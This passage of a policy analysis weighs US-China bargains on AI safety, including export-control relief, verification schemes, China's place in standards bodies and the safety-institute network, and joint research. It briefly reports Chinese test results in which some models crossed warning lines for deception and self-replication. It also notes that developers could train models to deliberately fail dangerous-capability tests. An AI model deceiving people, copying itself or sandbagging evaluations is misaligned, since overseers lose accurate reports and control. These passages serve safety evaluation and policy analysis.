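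It is also unclear what the United States would give. McGuire imagines limits on both sides, with "modest constraints" on American AI. A country with a two-year lead would have little reason to accept them, and McGuire acknowledges that China would have little leverage in such negotiations. Beijing might prefer to keep building rather than sign a one-sided agreement. Widening the lead would also take time, and a dangerous open-weight model could appear before then.

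Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objects that pressure makes the talks harder. In a post quoted by Domino Theory, he writes that Anthropic's paper does not explain how deeper safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He also thinks publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical discussions harder.

The Chinese reaction to Anthropic's paper partly supports him. Anthropic published it on 14 May 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the timing inexplicable and complained that the company had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue, though the paper recommends both. But the distillation accusations and new chip controls of 2026 did not stop the two governments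 from meeting. They may make Chinese experts less willing to speak openly at the meetings, which is harder to observe.

### Should safety talks exclude bargaining?

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment support talks with China but oppose offering chips in exchange for safety commitments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that Washington should reject such a deal "just as it was rejected in 2024". He thinks the Geneva talks that year failed because the two sides expected to discuss different things.

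Matt Sheehan has taken a similar position. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, did not discuss trading chips for safety, but called any binding agreement on frontier AI "a long shot" and saw more room for narrow technical cooperation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues directly against such bargaining. He reasons that AI safety keeps changing, so a country has to want to solve the problem, and a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign government will not work. If Chinese officials want only chips, he would walk away.

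This is a strong argument against easing controls in exchange for effort, but it doesn't rule out every deal. If Washington eased controls in return for a promise to test models for dangerous skills, a Chinese laboratory could run weak tests and report that everything was fine. Other promises don't depend on enthusiasm. A country can comply grudgingly with a ban on publishing model weights, just as countries can accept nuclear inspections they dislike, and anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights.

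*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes that the dialogue involve no negotiation. Each side would share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and would act on what it learned for its own reasons. The proposal is modeled on the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on a promise from the other, and the governments negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement.

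They reject giving China better chips in return for limits on its open models. Chinese companies rely on open models to win users around the world, so Beijing would see the request as an attempt to hold those companies back. Washington would also be asking for limits that it does not impose at home, and its July 2025 AI plan praises the "geostrategic value" of open models. They write that any talks on export controls should be separate from the safety talks, which Washington should not use to limit Chinese capabilities.

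Their point about double standards is more a reason to improve a deal than to rule one out. Washington could offer to accept the same limits it wants from China. This would be politically difficult, and McGuire notes that restricting open models could raise free-speech problems under the US Constitution.

Keeping AI talks separate from trade talks makes sense for exchanges that both sides already want. During the Cold War, McGuire writes, Washington quietly worked with Moscow on locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither side needed concessions, since both wanted to keep control of their weapons. Separation does not help with commitments that China would otherwise refuse, because Washington would have to offer something in return, whether in the AI dialogue or in the trade negotiations that the same officials lead.

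### What the two countries traded in 2025

The United States and China have already traded relief from each other's export controls. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and factories in the United States and elsewhere soon faced shortages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States let H20 chip sales to China resume in July as a concession for access to rare-earth magnets. But a few weeks earlier, Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". These statements conflict, so the H20 is at best an uncertain example of such a trade.

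The exchange that autumn is a clearer example. The US published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September, and China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls in October. After Trump and Xi met, both governments suspended their new measures for a year as part of a wider trade deal. They renewed the suspensions in November 2026, but only for two months.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
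|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| New controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sending items with military uses to 16 American entities | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| General ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists the Chinese measures in the second row. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes the extension in the third row to the latest round of trade talks. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use the metals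 in the last row, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China kept its ban on selling them to the American military.

These exchanges show that both governments will give up controls in return for something they want, but each side mostly withdrew a recent threat. The Affiliates Rule was only about six weeks old when Washington suspended it, and companies already on the Entity List stayed there. The exchange did not include the equipment controls or the limits on the most advanced chips.

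The trade was also easy to check and to reverse. Manufacturers could tell within weeks whether their magnets had arrived, and either government could have restored its controls if the other cheated. An AI safety commitment on secret training or the quality of a laboratory's tests would lack both advantages.

China got relief from the Affiliates Rule by withholding rare earths and then agreeing to supply them, without promising anything about AI. As long as that works, Beijing can trade minerals for relief instead of making AI safety commitments that limit what it can develop. Successful trades may also encourage both governments to create new controls so that they have more to bargain with.

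Rare earths could nevertheless make a safety deal more dependable. If Washington stopped promised deliveries of chips, China could restrict rare earth exports again. That threat would give Washington a reason to keep its word, which would raise p. But Washington would still need a way to respond if China broke its promise after receiving equipment.

### What would the agreement have to say?

Under the commitment Mallaby proposes, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and would bar companies from publishing the models' weights. He does not define which models would count as powerful. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated him, objected that a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, while the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous things.

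A narrower rule would be easier to write. The two countries could agree on a set of hacking and biology tests and ban the publication of weights for any model that scored above an agreed level. They would have to update the tests regularly, because a fixed score would soon become too easy to reach or fail to cover new dangers. Testers would need to keep some questions secret so companies could not train their models to fail them on purpose.

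China may now have less to lose by committing to restrict dangerous open models. A Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that their company was unsure how much longer it could keep its models open, and Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private. If Beijing is going to restrict dangerous open models anyway, Washington should not concede much in return for a promise to do so. Mallaby answers that a promise would still help, because China might otherwise restrict a dangerous model at home but allow companies to release it abroad.

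Verification depends on what China promises:

- *No publication of dangerous weights.* American testers could download any published model and test it. They would not need access to China's laboratories.
- *Government review before release.* American officials would need to see the tests and some of the results to know whether China's existing reviews, which began with political content, also covered hacking or biological weapons.
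- *Limits on training.* Inspectors would need access to data centres and records of chip use. McGuire thinks a deal that limited China's progress would be impossible to verify, and for secret training he is probably right without such access.

The United States would also want to know where its chips went. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Rhodium Group describes two methods, tracking features built into the chips and regular visits by auditors. Beijing has already objected to suspected tracking features in the H20 chip, so it might accept visits more readily. Visits would still be a significant concession, because they would let Americans into Chinese data centres.

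Both sides would need to know what happens after a breach. If a company published a banned model without permission, the Chinese government might not be at fault, and cancelling the whole deal would be excessive. The agreement could give Beijing a few days to remove the model from Chinese sites and punish the company, and suspend deliveries only if Beijing did not act. Copies would remain online elsewhere, however, so the government could prevent later releases but not undo the first.

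Granting the relief in stages would give China a continuing reason to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China loses 4 units of value in each of the five years it keeps a commitment, and that the relief is worth 30 in total. If China receives all the relief at the start, it can leave after one year, keep the 30 and avoid the remaining loss of 16. If it instead receives 6 at the end of each year in which it complies, leaving early would spare it a loss of 4 a year but forfeit a gain of 6.

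This works only if China trusts Washington to deliver, because by the end of each year China has already given up 4. If it thinks there is only an even chance of receiving the 6, the expected value is 3 and it should refuse. The chance would have to be above two-thirds for China to gain by accepting. Depositing money with a third country, for China to collect if deliveries stopped, could offset some of the risk.

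American law makes that level of trust hard to reach. The Commerce Department can change its rules without a vote in Congress, and lawmakers have pressed for tighter controls while Trump was relaxing them. Even an administration willing to grant relief might deliver it late. In 2025 tens of thousands of export licence applications were stuck at the department, which had lost many specialists, according to The Wire China. A law granting relief would be harder to reverse, but Congress is unlikely to pass one given the support there for tougher controls.

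### Washington cannot recall delivered equipment

Instalments suit chips and memory better than they suit chipmaking equipment. A chip factory needs a complete set of equipment before it can produce anything, so a tenth of it each year would be of little use at first. Once the factory has the full set, it can make chips whether or not China keeps its promise. Its engineers also learn from the equipment, as Chinese engineers learned from Soviet reactors, and may help domestic companies build replacements.

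Even stopping chip sales takes time to have an effect, a few years by McGuire's estimate, because laboratories keep using the chips they have. He says an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer's rented computing power immediately. Mallaby replied that the company might not know which customers were Chinese. An agreement would solve that problem if it let Chinese laboratories rent under their own names. But they would know that Washington could cut them off in the middle of a training run, so p would be low.

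If China broke its safety commitments, Washington would have to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to halt sales of chipmaking equipment again. By then, their companies would have Chinese orders to lose, and their governments might not agree that China had broken the deal. An equipment deal would need both governments' consent at the start and a clear rule for when they would suspend sales.

Allowing foreign companies to service equipment is a more practical form of relief. Chinese factories already own many foreign machines, and ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued to maintain some that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC relies on. Anthropic wants to end this servicing. Washington could instead promise to keep allowing it for listed factories and older machines, as long as Chinese companies did not publish the weights of models above the agreed danger level.

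Servicing for its existing machines would be worth less to China than new machines, but it would keep current production from falling. Washington would give up a way to reduce Chinese factories' output without adding new machines to them. It could end the arrangement one factory at a time by stopping shipments of spare parts and visits from foreign engineers.

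## Would seats in standards bodies and safety-institute networks matter to China?

Washington would give up far less by offering China a seat in an international body than by offering chipmaking equipment. Wang Yi asked in October 2026 for a part in discussing global rules for AI, and a seat would come close to that. But China already holds posts in the main bodies that write AI standards, so more posts there would add little.

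China has no seat in the network of government AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union founded in 2024. The network now writes common methods for testing advanced models. A full seat would probably appeal to Beijing, mainly as recognition, and Beijing might make a small commitment in return.

### What China already has

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write voluntary technical standards that buyers and regulators often later require. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, dates from 2017. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), it has more than 100 registered Chinese experts. They take part in all five of its working groups and head two, one on data and one on the computing methods behind AI systems. They have led the writing of six published standards, including one on keeping automated AI systems controllable,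 and are leading five more.

The United States runs SC 42's secretariat through its national standards institute, ANSI. ISO lists Wael Diab as the committee's chair until the end of 2027. Support for a Chinese successor is one of the few things Washington could still offer in SC 42, though ANSI would probably dislike the idea.

China is also well placed in the parent committee, JTC 1, which covers information technology in general. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* describes a meeting in Chengdu in November 2025, where 29 of the 100 or more delegates were Chinese. A Chinese expert chairs JTC 1's subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, and others head groups on smart cities and unmanned aircraft. Chinese chairs still face opposition from other members. Japan, the United States and Britain questioned how much the brain–computer subcommittee should cover.

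The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets telecommunications standards. On 16 November 2026 its members re-elected China to its 48-country council for 2027–2030. Xinhua reports that China has sat on the council since 1972. A Chinese executive, Cheng Jianjun, also kept a seat on the twelve-member board that interprets the radio rules, and is due to chair it in 2027.

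Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as ITU secretary-general at the same conference with 164 of 173 votes. She ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The conference also made AI standards a priority for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. China will have a say in that work regardless of what Washington offers.

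Chinese companies care about these bodies for commercial reasons. SESEC reports on a meeting at which Huawei, Alibaba and two state-linked institutes discussed their work in SC 42, the ITU and the group that sets internet standards. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets and complying with the rules there.

But holding posts has not committed China to the standards it helps to write. China leads SC 42's work on guidance about generative AI risks. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud experts who contribute to that guidance were also proposing a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international framework, but SESEC reports that they expected to change too much of the technical content for the Chinese standard to count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish their own version first.

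China also controls access to its own standards committees. By December 2025 it planned 344 national and industry standards on AI, 64 more than in July. That month it published three on large models, and Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two. Foreign governments that offered China a seat could reasonably ask for more places for their companies on China's committees in return.

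### The network that China is not in

The safety institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) called it a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* adds that Britain took over as coordinator.

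In mid-2026 the network's members were still the original ten: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, was not a member either, so the network's failure to expand is not only about China.

At a meeting in Seoul that summer, the network completed its first guidance on how to test models. The British institute describes it in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside testers and covers four subjects:

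- deciding what a test is meant to find out, and choosing suitable benchmarks
- using the same settings and scoring rules, so that two testers can compare their results
- improving the prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can
- keeping records and finding errors in the test itself

These details can decide whether a model looks dangerous. A tester who gives a model one attempt at a hacking task may miss a skill that another tester would find by allowing more attempts and better tools.

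The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. After the members reached a preliminary consensus on testing, NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Early drafts therefore influence what the members agree on, and China has no part in writing them.

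China can still read the finished guidance, because the network publishes it, but it cannot get the material that members withhold. Canada's institute, for instance, recommends that testers withhold sensitive details, such as their data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and the techniques that get past a model's safeguards.

AI companies also share safety methods through a closed channel. Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they share the method with other developers through the industry group Frontier Model Forum. Chinese companies have mostly organised separately. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, while only three had signed the international version by early 2025.

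### What the Bletchley invitation achieved

Britain tried partial inclusion in November 2023, when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, doubted that China would be an honest partner, citing its cover-up of the 2002 SARS outbreak and its treatment of multilateral bodies. But City AM's *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless* argued that chip controls alone would not keep dangerous AI out of Chinese hands, because developers needed fewer chips each year for the same training run.

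China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. China signed the summit's declaration, along with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it was not binding.

The hosts excluded China from some events. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. According to MR Online, the organisers kept Chinese delegates out of most public events on the second day. China still came, which suggests Beijing will accept some exclusion if it can sign the main document as an equal.

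The most important result of inviting China to Bletchley was the Chinese AI safety institute that followed. Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at the summit, which gave some Chinese experts the idea of setting up a counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the Chinese body back to the summit, but also reports that Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. The invitation therefore probably sped up a change that was already under way. Britain got this result without paying for it, and could not have made it a condition of the invitation because nobody had thought of it yet.

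The declaration had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but was not among the governments that agreed there to build the network of institutes. That autumn, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), a commentary in the state-owned China Daily, objected to excluding Beijing from writing global norms.

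### How China built a counterpart

It is unclear whether the founders of the safety-institute network shut China out or China was not ready to join. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists several possible explanations: Chinese ministries moved slowly, the organisers wanted only friendly countries, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Some Chinese experts did join meetings in San Francisco as individuals.

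China had no official institute to send. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out during the San Francisco meeting that several government-linked bodies were doing similar work. Singer and colleagues describe groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing for the role in 2024, some of which claimed on their websites to represent the Chinese institute.

China settled the matter with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. This spared Beijing from choosing a single winner, although the network left out two groups founded in 2024, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai. DigiChina lists eight members:

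| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua University, Peking University |
| Research laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Institutes under the industry ministry | CAICT, which studies information technology, and CCID, which works on industrial development |

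The association's founders seem to have built it to give foreigners a counterpart. Its website was only in English at launch and described its role as "representing China in dialogue" with safety institutes abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it to foreign audiences as China's equivalent of those institutes. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

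Singer and colleagues found that at the start, in mid-2025, the association had no separate staff, research team or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. It did not test models, though CAICT and the laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai do.

A year later, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) still described CnAISDA as a network of institutions with no testing capacity of its own. China's ministries hold the power to regulate AI, and none has given any of it to CnAISDA. If Britain or the United States gave CnAISDA a seat, its delegates could discuss test methods but could not promise that DeepSeek or Alibaba would use them.

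An invitation might help fix this. The Asia Society expects talks with Washington could push Beijing to concentrate its testing in fewer, more powerful institutions. Foreign governments would gain more from such an institution than from any statement CnAISDA could sign today.

CnAISDA has kept looking for foreign partners. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards, with more than 70 participants. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that participants included people from British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations, all countries that belong to the network. It does not say that any of them worked for a safety institute. A month earlier, the Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously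 with Chinese safety experts.

### Why Beijing might want a seat

The commercial case for a seat is that it could give China a say in how Chinese models are tested. CAISI and its British counterpart already publish assessments of these models, and Chinese developers have no say over the methods. The European Union's AI Office, which also belongs to the network, can regulate. If it bases its tests on the network's guidance, a Chinese company that sells a model in Europe will have to follow rules that its government did not help to write.

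China would particularly like other countries to accept tests done in China, so that its companies need to pass only once. Participants at the July meeting in Shanghai discussed this as "mutual recognition". The network could not grant it, because each government decides which tests it accepts, but recognition would first require agreement on testing methods.

A seat in the safety-institute network would probably matter to China more for standing than for its practical effect. The network's members are technical bodies and their guidance is voluntary, so a seat would change little in the short run. But the network includes Kenya and not China, which has the second-best AI models, and Chinese commentators have noticed. With a full seat, China would be recognized as one of the countries that decide how to judge AI.

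A seat would give China a modest amount of new information. Members hear about new test methods before publication and can ask colleagues what went wrong with earlier ones. That could help China, since Singer and colleagues note that the quality of Chinese safety tests is sometimes unclear. But China probably wouldn't receive the most sensitive results, which even current members have reason to keep from one another.

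### Why it might decline

China would be joining the safety-institute network after its members had settled its purpose and published their first guidance. The United States is publicly known to have influenced that guidance. Beijing objects to rules set by a small group of countries, and joining would make it hard to repeat that complaint about this one.

China is also building its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began work in July on a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. An official at a Chinese standards institute told the committee meeting in December 2025 that China used to take its testing methods from abroad. He expected it to develop them at home in future, along with chips and models. As China invests more in its own tests, it gains less from helping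 others write theirs.

China can also discuss AI in other forums. It prefers the United Nations, has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, and agreed in September 2026 to a direct dialogue with the United States.

These alternatives don't fully replace the network. UN talks on AI deal more with broad principles than test methods, the new Chinese organisation has no major Western democracy among its members, and the dialogue with Washington leaves out Europe, Japan and Singapore. CnAISDA's launch document also called for both kinds of forum, with the UN as the "central platform" and the safety institutes sharing their methods. Chinese officials may therefore see a seat as an addition to their own forums, as long as it doesn't look like a request to join a Western club.

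### The Western objections

The most serious objection to including China is that a tester may learn details of a model's design and ways to draw out its hidden abilities, both of which could help a competitor. American companies let institutes test their models before release voluntarily, and they could refuse all such testing if they thought the results might reach Beijing. The loss for safety could then outweigh the gain from including China.

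Two of CnAISDA's members add to the concern. CCID also works for the military industry, helping turn civilian technology into military products and military technology into civilian ones. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List. When Chinese researchers say that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, American officials tend to take this as a request for technology.

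Beijing responds that security is an excuse. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". That position will not reassure American companies that want to protect their models.

A better reply is that members can choose what to share. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, list information that would carry very little risk to share: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and the definition of an AI incident. They recommend against giving even the existing members shared access to unreleased models, and suggest that methods for national-security tests stay among countries that already exchange intelligence.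 The network therefore needs to restrict some sharing to a smaller group of members, whether or not China joins.

The last item on their list would be useful soon, because Washington and Beijing have not yet defined which incidents their new warning channel is for.

The second objection is about China's influence on the network. China's own tests check whether a model's answers could harm the country's image, and its delegates might try to bring such political standards into the network. They might also slow down a group that works by consensus. These are real drawbacks, though smaller than they would be in a body that makes rules. Delegates comparing scoring methods for a hacking test have few chances to argue about political speech, and the other members could publish their guidance without China if it blocked them.

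The third objection, bad faith, matters less here than in most agreements with China, because the British institute could rerun any Chinese safety test of an open-weight model. It could not rerun tests of models that Chinese companies keep private.

### Full member or observer?

Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership. They suggest the lower two as ways to bring in China or individual Chinese institutions.

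| Level | Rights | Drawback for a deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | A vote, leadership of working groups, all shared material | Washington would probably refuse |
| Associate member | Working groups and some material, but no vote | China would rank below Kenya |
| Observer | Particular projects, by invitation | China gets little that it cannot read later |

Observer status is the easiest level of participation for Washington to accept, but it may be worth nothing to Beijing. In the earlier test, p(B − A) − D + R > C, suppose with invented numbers that a core seat is worth 20 to China and the published guidance alone is worth 14. If the seat has an even chance of lasting and creates no dependence, the expected gain is 3. Recognition worth 5 would bring the total to 8. Observer status might be worth only 16, for an expected gain of 1, and the visibly lower rank could subtract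 2. China would then be 1 worse off for joining.

At the Bletchley summit, China accepted exclusion from some sessions because it still signed the declaration as a full participant. The network could get around this problem the same way, by giving China the ordinary title of member and keeping sensitive work in smaller groups that also exclude several other members. A short joint project on a single test would be an easier start, and either side could let it end without a public break.

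For a gain of about 8, the members could ask China to name one institution with the authority to test Chinese models, and to publish results obtained with the network's methods. They could not expect China to delay a release or limit training. The request should set a deadline, since China might otherwise take the seat and leave CnAISDA as it is.

Britain would be the natural country to approach China. It coordinates the network, it invited China in 2023, and its institute has contacted Chinese organisations before. In practice, Britain would still need American consent, because CAISI does much of the technical work and would be hard to replace if Washington withdrew.

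## Would Chinese scientists and laboratories value joint AI safety research?

Scientists can compare safety tests without their government having a seat in a network. Chinese and foreign researchers already write papers together and meet to discuss AI risks, and many Chinese researchers would probably like to do more. But joint research would be a weak reward for Chinese safety commitments, because the scientists who benefit from it do not decide what China promises. Washington would also lose the safety gains if it stopped the work to punish a broken promise.

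Its value also depends on who is judging it.

| Group | What joint work offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Co-authors, publication abroad, sometimes money and computing power | Refused travel, or suspicion of passing on secrets |
| Company laboratories | Better tests and a safer reputation with foreign customers | Leaked methods, and published evidence that their models are dangerous |
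| State institutes | Recognition abroad as China's testers | Exposure of weaknesses in Chinese systems |
| Ministries | Information about American AI | Leaks, and foreign influence over Chinese rules |

### What China already produces

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly, with the monthly number of papers rising almost fourfold in two years. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, counted 11 key research groups and nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before its publication in May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's later figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. By then there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The later paper counts are for single months, which can be unusual, and a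 wider search may explain some of the new groups.

Much less is known about how many of these papers have foreign authors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, but most American safety papers had no foreign author. The complete data end in 2022, before the recent growth in Chinese safety research.

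Chinese institutes can also do this work alone. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks. All 21 authors work at Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This raises what China can get without a deal (A in the earlier test).

The best-known Chinese tests for extreme risks come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote about one in ten of the papers Concordia counted. The first version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, deceiving people and copying themselves. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. The laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" at which developers should stop. No model crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking.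 Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-replication.

The second version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder hacking scenarios and tests of whether one model can persuade another. It also examined whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks it found.

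Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai laboratory's results similar to Anthropic's own. That makes a joint project easier, because both sides could start from findings they accept. It also suggests that the laboratory does not need American help to find the main dangers. Those dangers have probably grown since the first tests. In August 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

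### What company laboratories would want

Chinese AI companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested others privately, and the count weights minor and major models equally. Still, this is a poor record for an industry in which seventeen companies have signed domestic safety commitments.

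Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department, Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In November, five people from Concordia and three from Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese company that wants an outside safety partner can therefore find one in China.

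A foreign partner could offer more experience and more credibility with foreign customers, but would also bring more risk. American agencies named Z.ai in their September accusations of distillation. That gives the company good reason to keep American researchers away from its training methods, since anything they learn could be used in another accusation.

Access to the best American models would interest Chinese laboratories most. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and study how it works inside, but outsiders can study Claude or GPT that closely only if the developer helps. So American researchers need a joint project less than Chinese ones do. Washington would be very unlikely to approve such access. Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls giving Chinese institutions the newest American models, even for cyber defence, "politically radioactive".

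### What the scientists say, and whether Beijing listens

Senior Chinese scientists have described the dangers of AI as strongly as their Western colleagues have. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps lead CnAISDA, warning in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi, senior author of *ForesightSafety Bench*, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

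The same people take part in most of the scientists' dialogues. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a scientific exchange that May, has Yao on its steering committee, along with Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All of them spoke for themselves, not their institutions. An earlier series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also produced joint statements, and its meeting in Venice identified verification as a subject for joint research.

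These dialogues show that a group of prominent Chinese scientists wants to cooperate. They are weaker evidence about Chinese scientists in general, because organisers invite people who are already worried about AI.

Some participants do have influence at home. Zhou also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. Its vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's test results. A method that Shanghai developed with foreigners could therefore become part of Chinese standards. American officials will also see a reason for caution, because Zhou's role indirectly links the project to Chinese police researchers.

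Concern about extreme risks extends beyond AI scientists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI's use in biology. But that month the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Officials can support joint research on AI's dangers and still reject limits on its development.

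The Communist Party also restricts what scientists and companies can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer on the "surprising consensus" about safeguards among leading developers in both countries, but warns that the Party's political goals come first. A Chinese researcher who agrees with a foreign colleague about deceptive models may still be unable to publish a test that embarrasses the government.

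### Which topics can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues look for research that rivals can do together without much danger to either. They ask whether a project could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one side catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. They judge verification and shared protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

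| Subject | What the two sides could share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat later |
| Protocols | Definitions of incidents and rules for reporting them | Governments bend the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Open software for running tests | A partner uses shared computers to build something harmful |
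| Evaluations | How to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave | Testers reveal weapons knowledge or ways past safeguards |

Joint work on verification is easier because verification confirms a claim already made. If China declares that a training run used a certain amount of computing power, a method for checking that figure would not help anyone train a better model. Both sides also have a reason to help build the verification tool, since neither would trust one the other had designed alone. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws in it, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be found. Using the tool is more sensitive than designing it, because inspectors might see a data centre's chips and security systems.

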